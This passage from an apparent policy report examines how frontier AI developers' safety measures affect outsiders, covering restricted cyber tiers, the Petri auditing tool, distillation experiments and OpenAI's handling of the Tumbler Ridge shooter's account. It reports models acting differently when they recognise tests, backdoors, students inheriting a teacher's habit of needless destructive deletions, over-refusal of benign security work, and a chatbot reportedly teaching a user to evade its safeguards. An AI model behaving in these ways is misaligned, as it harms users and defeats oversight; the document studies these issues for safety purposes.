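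Sacks's argument is convincing for log analysis, because GLM-5.2 could do it and so blocking it on Fable protected nobody. The argument doesn't extend to finding flaws that only the best closed model can find, where a refusal may deny an attacker help they can't get elsewhere. Kothari's proposal suits those tasks better, but Hugging Face's experience exposed a practical weakness. Victims don't choose when they will need access, and vetting that starts after a break-in will often finish too late. Developers could avoid this by approving security teams in advance and no longer blocking work they themselves class as benign.

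### Who gets the less restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to give users different levels of access before the break-in. Through Project Glasswing, its main scheme, Anthropic gives selected partners a Mythos model for defensive security. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, counted about 12 partners in April, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Forrester's June review also lists the US government and approved biology researchers among those with access to Mythos 5.

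Mythos keeps its refusal training. Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5.1 and found that it refused malicious tasks about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with benign and dual-use security work.

Security teams outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards interfere with legitimate defensive work. The program loosens the cyber restrictions on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for verified teams, but it does not yet cover Opus 5.5. These teams therefore have to choose between Anthropic's newest Opus model and a less restricted one.

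OpenAI's vetting scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and its wider set of security models and tools is called Daybreak. In August it divided Daybreak into a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Both tiers are for approved users only. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced security functions to a group of testers before extending them to the Blue tier.

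OpenAI's next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers in November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's statement that the model beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. GPT-6 Cyber users face extra identity checks and closer monitoring. "Thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole, so it is much larger than Glasswing was in April.

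Public bodies have benefited from Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its security models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, meant to support people who protect systems such as power grids and water supplies.

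People without a recognised employer or an established record will probably find it hardest to qualify, although some of them find important flaws. Foreign organisations were also excluded in June, when the government at first allowed Mythos 5 back only for American ones. Even those admitted face limits, and TechCrunch reported complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

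### From flaws found to flaws fixed

The clinic that uses the note-taking software will never join Glasswing or Daybreak, but it can still benefit if a participant finds a flaw in its browser or router. For that to happen, the participant has to report the flaw, the maintainers (the people responsible for the software) have to confirm and fix it, and the clinic has to install the update.

OpenAI's November examples at least include repairs. The company said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and a critical one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The news site CyberScoop reported that the model had also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the owners had patched all the flaws. TechCrunch made a more modest claim, describing the Linux work as preparing patches for 948 "potential issues",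 and put the cost of the search at $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per issue.

Public agencies provide evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's word alone. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the suppliers have published fixes for all four. CERT Polska, a Polish cyber-response team, used the models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. This is a clear spillover, because anyone with an affected router benefits from installing the update, even if they have never used an AI model.

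A joint report in November by ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, tested how often such findings are real. It covered 27 software projects and several frontier models, including OpenAI's. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84. That rate excludes any reports the maintainers had not assessed, and more of those could be doubtful.

A high confirmation rate means maintainers spend less time on false reports, but real flaws also take time to handle. If checking one proposed patch took a hypothetical two hours, checking 948 would take 1,896 hours, or about a year's work for one person. OpenAI's account of its public-sector work gives the number of flaws and fixes but not the hours maintainers spent, so it can't show whether AI has reduced or increased their work.

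OpenAI is trying to do more of the repairs itself. It says it now uses significant computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two new tools, Red Team and Defense Factory. Red Team tries to break into an application and checks whether a patch stops the attack, while Defense Factory traces known flaws through the code and drafts fixes. Engineers still have to review and test each fix before using it.

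A patch can also put people at risk until they install it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. If the clinic doesn't update its router for a year, the release of many new patches in that time may make the clinic less safe.

Some of these repairs would probably have happened without restricted models. The Government of Alberta has used generally available Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its systems. Trusted access deserves credit for a patch only if the generally available models missed the flaw or refused to look for it. Anthropic and OpenAI could test this by running both kinds of model on the same code and publishing the differences.

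### Whether restricted tiers shut out rivals

A company that supplies something its rivals need can gain by giving them a worse version. Economists call this foreclosure. Suppose a small security firm builds a testing service on a developer's model, and the developer sells a testing service too. If the developer keeps its best model for itself and chosen partners, the small firm may lose customers for reasons unrelated to its own work.

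Besanson models the developer's gain from foreclosure with two quantities. The "tier gap" is the difference in ability between the restricted and public models, divided by the restricted model's ability. If the restricted model scores 100 on a test and the public one scores 70, the gap is 0.3. "Partner exclusivity" is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. The gain rises with each quantity as long as the other is above zero. For security work in April, Besanson put the gap between Mythos Preview and the public Opus 4.7 at 0.25 to 0.40 and exclusivity at 0.95.

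The exclusivity figure looks too low. Besanson also says Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, so 12 partners would mean that over 99.99 per cent were excluded, unless larger customers count for more. Correcting the figure hardly changes the result, which depends mostly on the gap. A bigger problem is that the basic model has a single supplier. Besanson argues that competition among public models doesn't reduce the gain from a restricted one, but a rival developer can release a model comparable to the restricted one. OpenAI now offers its own security models to thousands of people.

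The model covers only the developer's private incentive. Besanson accepts that restricting a model to partners can still benefit society if the withheld capability endangers outsiders. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm the restriction actually prevents:

net benefit = (share of harm prevented × harm from open release) − cost of the restriction

Suppose, again with invented figures, that open release of a model would cause $500 million of harm a year, and that restricting it would cost shut-out defenders, rivals and their customers $100 million a year. The restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20 per cent of the harm. If it prevents 60 per cent, society gains $200 million a year. If it prevents only 10 per cent, because attackers can do nearly all the same damage with an open-weight model, society loses $50 million a year. The developer gains from shutting out rivals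 in both cases, so its wish to restrict a model is poor evidence that the restriction works.

The share must have been close to zero for the technique that led to the June withdrawal, if Anthropic's tests were right. It is probably much higher for flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic's July guide sets roughly the right threshold, because it treats finding a flaw as high-risk only when other widely available models can't find it. The guide's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of software. In December 2021, a model tricked into finding it would have helped an attacker a great deal. Every scanner now detects it, so the same answer would add nothing. A restriction that is justified today may therefore stop being justified within a year or two. The safety margin is harder to defend on these grounds, since much of what it blocks is available elsewhere.

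Glasswing includes Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, which suggests that Anthropic isn't using the program to shut out competitors. Small security companies are the ones that stand to lose, and they have more reason to worry about OpenAI, which decides who may use GPT-6 Cyber while selling its own penetration-testing product, Red Team. OpenAI does work with partner firms, but it bars some trusted-access customers from extending that access to their own customers. It could address this concern by publishing its admission criteria and applying them equally to companies that compete with Red Team.

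One of Anthropic's restrictions is hard to judge by the harm it prevents. Fable and Opus 5.5 also reroute a narrow set of requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable's help page lists large cyberattacks and biological weapons as the dangers behind its safeguards, and neither has much to do with chip design. There may be a safety reason, since OpenAI's framework includes self-improving AI among its tracked dangers. But engineers at Anthropic's competitors are the people most likely to encounter this block.

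## What other developers gain

Closed laboratories share some of their safety work with competitors. Anthropic's competitors can download the software it uses to test Claude for deception, although they can't get Fable's help with designing a training system. Rivals can also learn from closed laboratories' papers, threat reports and model outputs. Evidence that outsiders use this work is a better sign that they benefit from it than an announcement, which shows only that a company has offered something.

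### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how a model behaves over long conversations. An auditor model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested, and a judge model then scores the transcript for problems such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so other developers get a tool that the company itself relies on. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 test scenarios. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, so version 3.0 can run tests with a product's real instructions and software.

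Outsiders use Petri, including the UK AI Security Institute, which built its sabotage tests on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits on each of four fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Users therefore don't need Anthropic's models to run Petri, although the example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* uses Claude in both roles.

A developer can even do without closed models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a trial of Petri on models that the researchers ran on their own machines. One check was whether its scores differed between a model with its refusals intact and one without them. Some of Petri's 38 scoring dimensions passed the checks and others failed, in some cases because they measured something unrelated to safety. Petri's creators had found its absolute scores unstable but its comparisons between models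 informative. A small developer can therefore use Petri to check whether a new version is worse than the previous one, but a good score is poor evidence that the model is safe.

Petri's standard settings also miss faults that its designers weren't looking for. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of how to find models with planted preferences, had to use its own scenarios and scoring because the standard ones target misaligned behaviour.

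In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Rivals now have less reason to worry that Anthropic could adjust the test to suit Claude. Anthropic still discloses little about the training it does when Claude scores badly.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI has shared two open-weight models, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that classify text according to a policy the user writes. An ordinary classifier infers a policy from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the note-taking firm could write a rule against including another patient's details in a draft and start applying it the same day. The larger model fits on one high-end graphics processor, so the firm could check transcripts without sending them to another company.

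OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based the public gpt-oss-safeguard models. In OpenAI's tests, Safety Reasoner did marginally better than the public models on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, and the difference on an older set was not statistically significant. OpenAI's advantage over a small firm probably lies more in its resources than in the quality of its model. In some launches OpenAI devoted as much as 16 per cent of its total computing power to safety reasoning. It also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and a small firm is unlikely to have that many.

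There is some evidence that developers have adopted the models. Mozilla.ai supports them in its library of filters and calls the smaller one the practical default on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce written policies, includes both. OpenAI also names the chat service Discord as an early tester. But in August 2026, OpenAI's model page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, showed only 5,595 downloads of the larger version in the previous month. ROOST, a group that promotes open safety tools and helped OpenAI with the release, reports 90.5 million monthly downloads for a filter that detects explicit images. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI's model, which needs far more expensive hardware, and it leaves out the smaller version. Still, it suggests that most developers who want a filter choose something simpler.

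Some developers may need a policy to start from. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. A toymaker like FoloToy would have to adapt them for much younger children.

### Testing a rival's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic used an agent built on Claude to produce thousands of simulated interactions with OpenAI's models. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control from any model it evaluated, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except OpenAI's o3.

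Each company got a test from people who hadn't trained its models and had no commercial reason to praise them. But each also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The models were already in use, so the tests could improve later versions but couldn't delay a release. Smaller developers took no part, but they benefited soon afterwards because Petri made the same kind of auditing agent available to everyone.

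Developers also learn from each other's reports of misuse. When OpenAI described the state-backed hackers it had cut off in 2024, other companies could search their own records for similar behaviour. But to find the same hackers, they would need details such as payment records and network addresses, which OpenAI could hardly publish without warning the hackers. How much such reports help is hard to tell, because a company that blocks an attacker after reading one has little reason to say so.

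The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is meant to let its members exchange sensitive safety information in private. This may be the best way to share details that attackers could use. But a small developer outside the forum gets only what the members publish, and outsiders can't check how much the members exchange or whether these exchanges have stopped any attackers.

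### A method that outsiders can repeat

A published method is more useful to a rival if the rival can check that it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train safer models. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

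For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five safety benchmarks and tried again. The scoring favoured methods that improved all the benchmarks together, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each fault also had one benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on this benchmark than the original model.

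The methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favours the agents. The humans had at most eight hours each and, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' best score also came from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck.

Outsiders can in principle repeat this part of the study. Chen and colleagues link to the code and benchmarks, the small models are public, and anyone can rent the graphics processor. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 per fault, plus the hardware. But the agents depend on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic could withdraw. A developer that only wants a safer model could skip the search and apply one of the winning methods. It wouldn't need a stronger model, because the rules forbade copying from one, and most of the methods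 used the small model's own outputs as training data.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment that matters most to a company with a frontier model, because only Anthropic has the early model it used. In that experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve a version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, the improved version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the comparison may overstate how well it did.

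The agents needed a benchmark for every fault, which limits what other developers can take from the study. The note-taking firm could adapt the hallucination benchmark, which penalises claims that a source doesn't support, but it would have to build one for missed allergies before any agent could work on that problem.

### Whether a copied model copies caution

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and a rival may do the same with a closed model's answers, with or without permission. The student doesn't inherit safeguards outside the teacher model, such as classifiers and account monitoring. It can learn the teacher's refusals, but a rival that collects only good answers to programming questions will have few refusals in its training data.

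A student model can still pick up habits that don't visibly appear in its training data. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a small Llama model to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do. They had this teacher write plans for harmless tasks, threw out every plan that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. They gave the student 100 tasks where deletion was possible but not requested. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

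Some of that increase came from distillation itself, which had taught the student to act immediately. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which let the models look into a problem before acting and included students of two harmless teachers.

| Model | Destructive action first | Trials that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
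| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the student learned something from the teacher's particular habit. The size of the effect is much less certain, because three training runs with the same models in the first test gave rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. Adding a second model to check the training data for hints of deletion removed one plan in 1,200 and did not reduce the effect.

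Caution can pass to a student too. Dang and colleagues gave the student of the reversible-action teacher tasks where deletion was correct, such as removing an account as policy required. The student took a reversible action instead in 82.7 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent for the original model. It may simply have imitated its teacher, because the filter had left reversible actions in the training data. *Imprinting* (2026) also found that a student followed its teacher in either accepting the risk of harm to people or choosing the safer option.

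A rival that trains on a closed model's answers may therefore pick up some of its caution without extra work. It is hard to say how much, because the researchers in these experiments deliberately trained one strong habit into the teachers. The effect was also smaller when Dang and colleagues used a Llama teacher and a student from another model family, Qwen. The destructive rate rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent. This result matters because a rival will usually have a different base model from the company it copies.

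One of their negative results may matter more for commercial models. They trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a certain phrase was present, and its students didn't inherit this conditional habit at all. Good refusals are also conditional, since they depend on who is asking and why. If conditional habits transfer poorly, a student could copy the teacher's general manner but little of its judgement about when to refuse. The result is only suggestive, because the teacher had learned the habit less strongly than the others. A rival that distils a closed model should still test the student's behaviour itself.

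### Why companies may do too little research

Safety research costs money before anyone knows whether it will work, and rivals can use the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these upfront costs and spillovers among the reasons frontier developers do too little safety research. Competition for market share worsens the shortfall, because a company that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

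Suppose a new test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of six developers $4 million by preventing accidents. Together they would save $24 million, so the test is worth building for the group. But no single developer will pay $10 million to save $4 million, and each would do better to wait for another to build it. More generally, if a project costs C and is worth b to each of n developers, a developer acting alone will pay only if b is greater than C, while the group gains whenever n × b is greater than C.

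The release of Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard is consistent with the theory, because Anthropic and OpenAI needed such tools for their own models and had already paid most of the development cost before they shared anything. The theory predicts shortages mainly of work that a developer wouldn't do for itself. One example is a component safety case for clinical notes, which would mostly help deployers and which developers don't currently offer.

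### An insurance mandate

Trout's remedy is to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. He favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it covers. In the example above, the insurer would pay for accidents at all six companies, so the $10 million test would save it $24 million. It would have a reason to fund the test and make every developer use it. It could also inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse cover to companies that ignored its safety rules.

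The requirement would leave out routine harms. Trout argues that insurers can do less to improve safety for small risks and faulty products, because customers and the threat of lawsuits already push companies to take care. A wrong dose in the clinic's notes would probably count as a routine harm, so the requirement would protect the distant hospital more than the patient.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays when things go wrong. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to the plan. An insurer can counter it only if it can identify careless developers and charge them more, and there have been few serious AI accidents to learn from. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation also point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or rewarded companies for merely completing checklists. A sole insurer would have no competitor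 to undercut it, but developers couldn't switch to another if its inspections were poor.

Another difficulty is who owns the insurer. Trout would bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because a company that insures itself hasn't passed the risk to anyone. But a mutual would still belong to the companies it is supposed to discipline. Each member would have a reason to watch the others because it would pay for their accidents, but all the members would share an interest in lax rules. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from a mandate, although it did not fund his paper.

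### Small public copies

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require any company that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of an "analog", a smaller model distilled from the original and made with the same data and objectives. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters as the original and would come out one to three months later. Outside researchers could study it directly to find faults and develop remedies, which the company could then apply to its closed model.

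The idea depends on remedies for small models working on large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Researchers found an internal adjustment to a model with 0.5 billion parameters that nearly stopped the behaviour. When they translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. In another experiment, researchers moved adjustments from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

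The main objection to the proposal is that these jumps are too small to settle the question. The widest is eightfold, while an analog at the proposed size would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on larger models, but those were at most 4.7 times larger. Some faults may appear only in the large model, and researchers who studied the analog would never see them. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that a fault in the large model might also pass to one analog and barely show in another. A backdoor might not pass on, because it resembles the conditional habit that their student models failed to inherit.

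The analog would probably also cost more than its supporters expect. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, including $70,053 for 5,700 hours of training on a graphics processor. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every parameter and every token, or piece of text. If the frontier model had learned from 15 trillion tokens, training the analog on all of them would take

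6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A modern processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 500,000 hours for this, which would cost about $6.1 million at the price Upadhyay and colleagues use. They argue that the developer can save money by reusing the larger model's data and systems, but most of the computation would remain. A large company could still afford it. A developer could save money by training the analog on less text, but the analog would then resemble the closed model less.

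### What closed laboratories take from open research

Critics of closed laboratories argue that they take more from open research than they return. Chen and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much they take. Its target models were all open-weight, though some came from companies that also sell closed models. For power seeking, 95 per cent of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, mostly a version that Stanford researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of earlier research, the improvement in sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of the possible gain. They did only one run of each kind, so the exact difference could be due to chance. Petri also uses public work, as it is built on Inspect, a public framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

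But much of what looks like open research came from large companies. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper by Google researchers. Upadhyay and colleagues cite the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow as examples of what openness has done for AI, but these came from Meta and Google. Any total would depend on how one credited such work and compared a benchmark with a model that cost many millions of dollars to train.

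It also isn't harmful in itself for a company to take more than it gives back, since Anthropic can use a Stanford method without leaving less of it for others. The complaint is stronger when a company holds back something it could share with little effort and that would help rivals make safer models. The results of failed experiments are a good candidate. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried 1,601 methods, and a developer that knew which ones had failed could avoid paying to test them again.

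## People who never use the model: warnings and accidents

A developer that monitors its users sometimes learns of a danger before anyone else. The people in danger may never have used its model, and they benefit from the monitoring only if the developer tells somebody who can act. Developers have harmed outsiders directly when models they were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

### From an automatic flag to the police

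OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The few cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a longer investigation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

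Anthropic's standard is vaguer. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the company writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

| Step | OpenAI: threats of violence in ChatGPT | Anthropic: biology cases in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Classifiers and other automated systems | In one case, a classifier that blocked a request |
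| Human review | Trained staff, then a longer investigation of the most serious cases | Threat investigators |
| Ban | As soon as OpenAI confirms a serious enough violation | Yes |
| Report to authorities | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "Where appropriate" |
| Warning to a possible victim | No such step published | No identifiable victim |

OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact, but both measures are meant to help the user. If a user tells the model he plans to kill his former partner, any warning to her has to come from the police. OpenAI might not know who she is, and the police are probably better at approaching her safely. But she then depends on OpenAI to report the threat and on the police to warn her.

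OpenAI also gives user data to governments that ask for it. It requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. Giving data on request helps only when the police already suspect someone.

If someone typed a threat into another company's product built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI would probably need that company's help to give the police the user's name. Under zero data retention, OpenAI's staff might also have no conversation to review. The person threatened is therefore probably less safe than if the user had typed the threat into OpenAI's own product.

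### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations involving gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home, then an educator and five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. Canadian police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

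Ten days after the shooting, OpenAI said in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) that it had considered referring the account to the police, but that the account had not appeared to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It added that it tries not to over-enforce its policies, to protect privacy and to avoid distressing people with unannounced police visits. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after it heard about the shooting.

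The attack came eight months after the ban, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that nothing looked imminent in June. The gap also suggests that imminence is a poor test for this kind of danger, because a person can be seriously dangerous for months before deciding when to attack.

The families suing OpenAI dispute its account of the review. According to McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, they claim that two employees who reviewed the conversations thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the software and the reviewers worked as intended, and the protection failed only when the company decided not to report what they had found.

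The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return. In September an American journalist published some of her conversations with ChatGPT. Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the journalist had learned the chatbot taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards.

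Nobody can know whether a call from OpenAI to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. The police had already removed guns from Van Rootselaar's home and later returned them, and they knew about her mental health problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. A call might have persuaded them to take the guns away again, or they might have treated it as one more worrying fact about a person they already knew.

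### What OpenAI changed

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, listed changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could report a user who hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. It promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

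OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rules. Such a review might have led someone to look at Van Rootselaar's account again, depending on when the new criteria took effect.

The threshold for reporting users that OpenAI published in April is almost the same as the one it gave in February. Both require an imminent and credible risk, but the April version covers "harm" rather than "serious physical harm". Yet OpenAI says it would now make the opposite decision about the same account. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the wording which users OpenAI will report, and would need figures or examples to find out.

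Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that when OpenAI described its safeguards a few days later, it did not mention the town.

On 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its law enforcement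 referrals. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas most people who write about violence aren't committing a crime.

As evidence that its referrals work, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases. In one, it told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July onwards.

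OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any particular figures. Readers will learn little from the number of referrals alone. They would learn more from how many of the people OpenAI reported turned out to be harmless, and how many attackers it had flagged earlier without reporting them.

### The lawsuits

Families, survivors, the local school district and the province of British Columbia have filed 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that OpenAI should have warned the police. The province sued in September. Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

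Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. That argument seems to apply more clearly to what ChatGPT wrote than to a decision not to call the police.

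A therapist knows each patient, while OpenAI can't assess all of its hundreds of millions of users. That matters less for Stacey's claim, because it concerns an account that OpenAI's staff had already read and discussed. But if a ruling in his favour made companies liable only for threats their staff had reviewed, they would have a reason to review fewer.

In another case, a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that he used it to produce false clinical reports about her and that it encouraged him to send her death threats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports her allegation that OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. Her lawyers say a judge did in less than one business day what OpenAI had refused to do for months.

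OpenAI could have helped her more easily than a stranger it had to identify, because she already knew about the danger and who was behind it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company considers reports from outsiders and tells them "as appropriate" whether it has acted. OpenAI therefore decides whether someone in her position learns that her stalker still has access.

The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others and helped people plan violence such as mass shootings.

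### How early to report

The case for reporting earlier is obvious after a shooting. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, told The Straits Times that OpenAI had missed an opportunity, though she acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult. In the same article, Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

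In an invented example, a company bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 200 people, including five of the ten attackers. Under a looser rule, it reports 1,000 people, including eight attackers. The company makes 40 reports for each attacker it finds under the strict rule. The looser rule adds 800 reports and finds three more attackers, or about 267 extra reports for each. If the police can stop one attacker in three, the extra 800 reports prevent one attack.

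Many people would accept 800 short, polite visits to prevent a mass shooting, but they might not if some of those visits ended in weeks of custody for innocent people. Frequent reports could also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, including some whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to get help.

OpenAI was probably right to stop expecting users to reveal a target or a date before reporting them to the police. It had already read the conversations of the users under review, so reporting more of them requires no extra surveillance, although it does send private messages to the police. A large increase in reports would be harder to justify until OpenAI publishes the outcomes of its first few hundred.

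### Anthropic's biology cases

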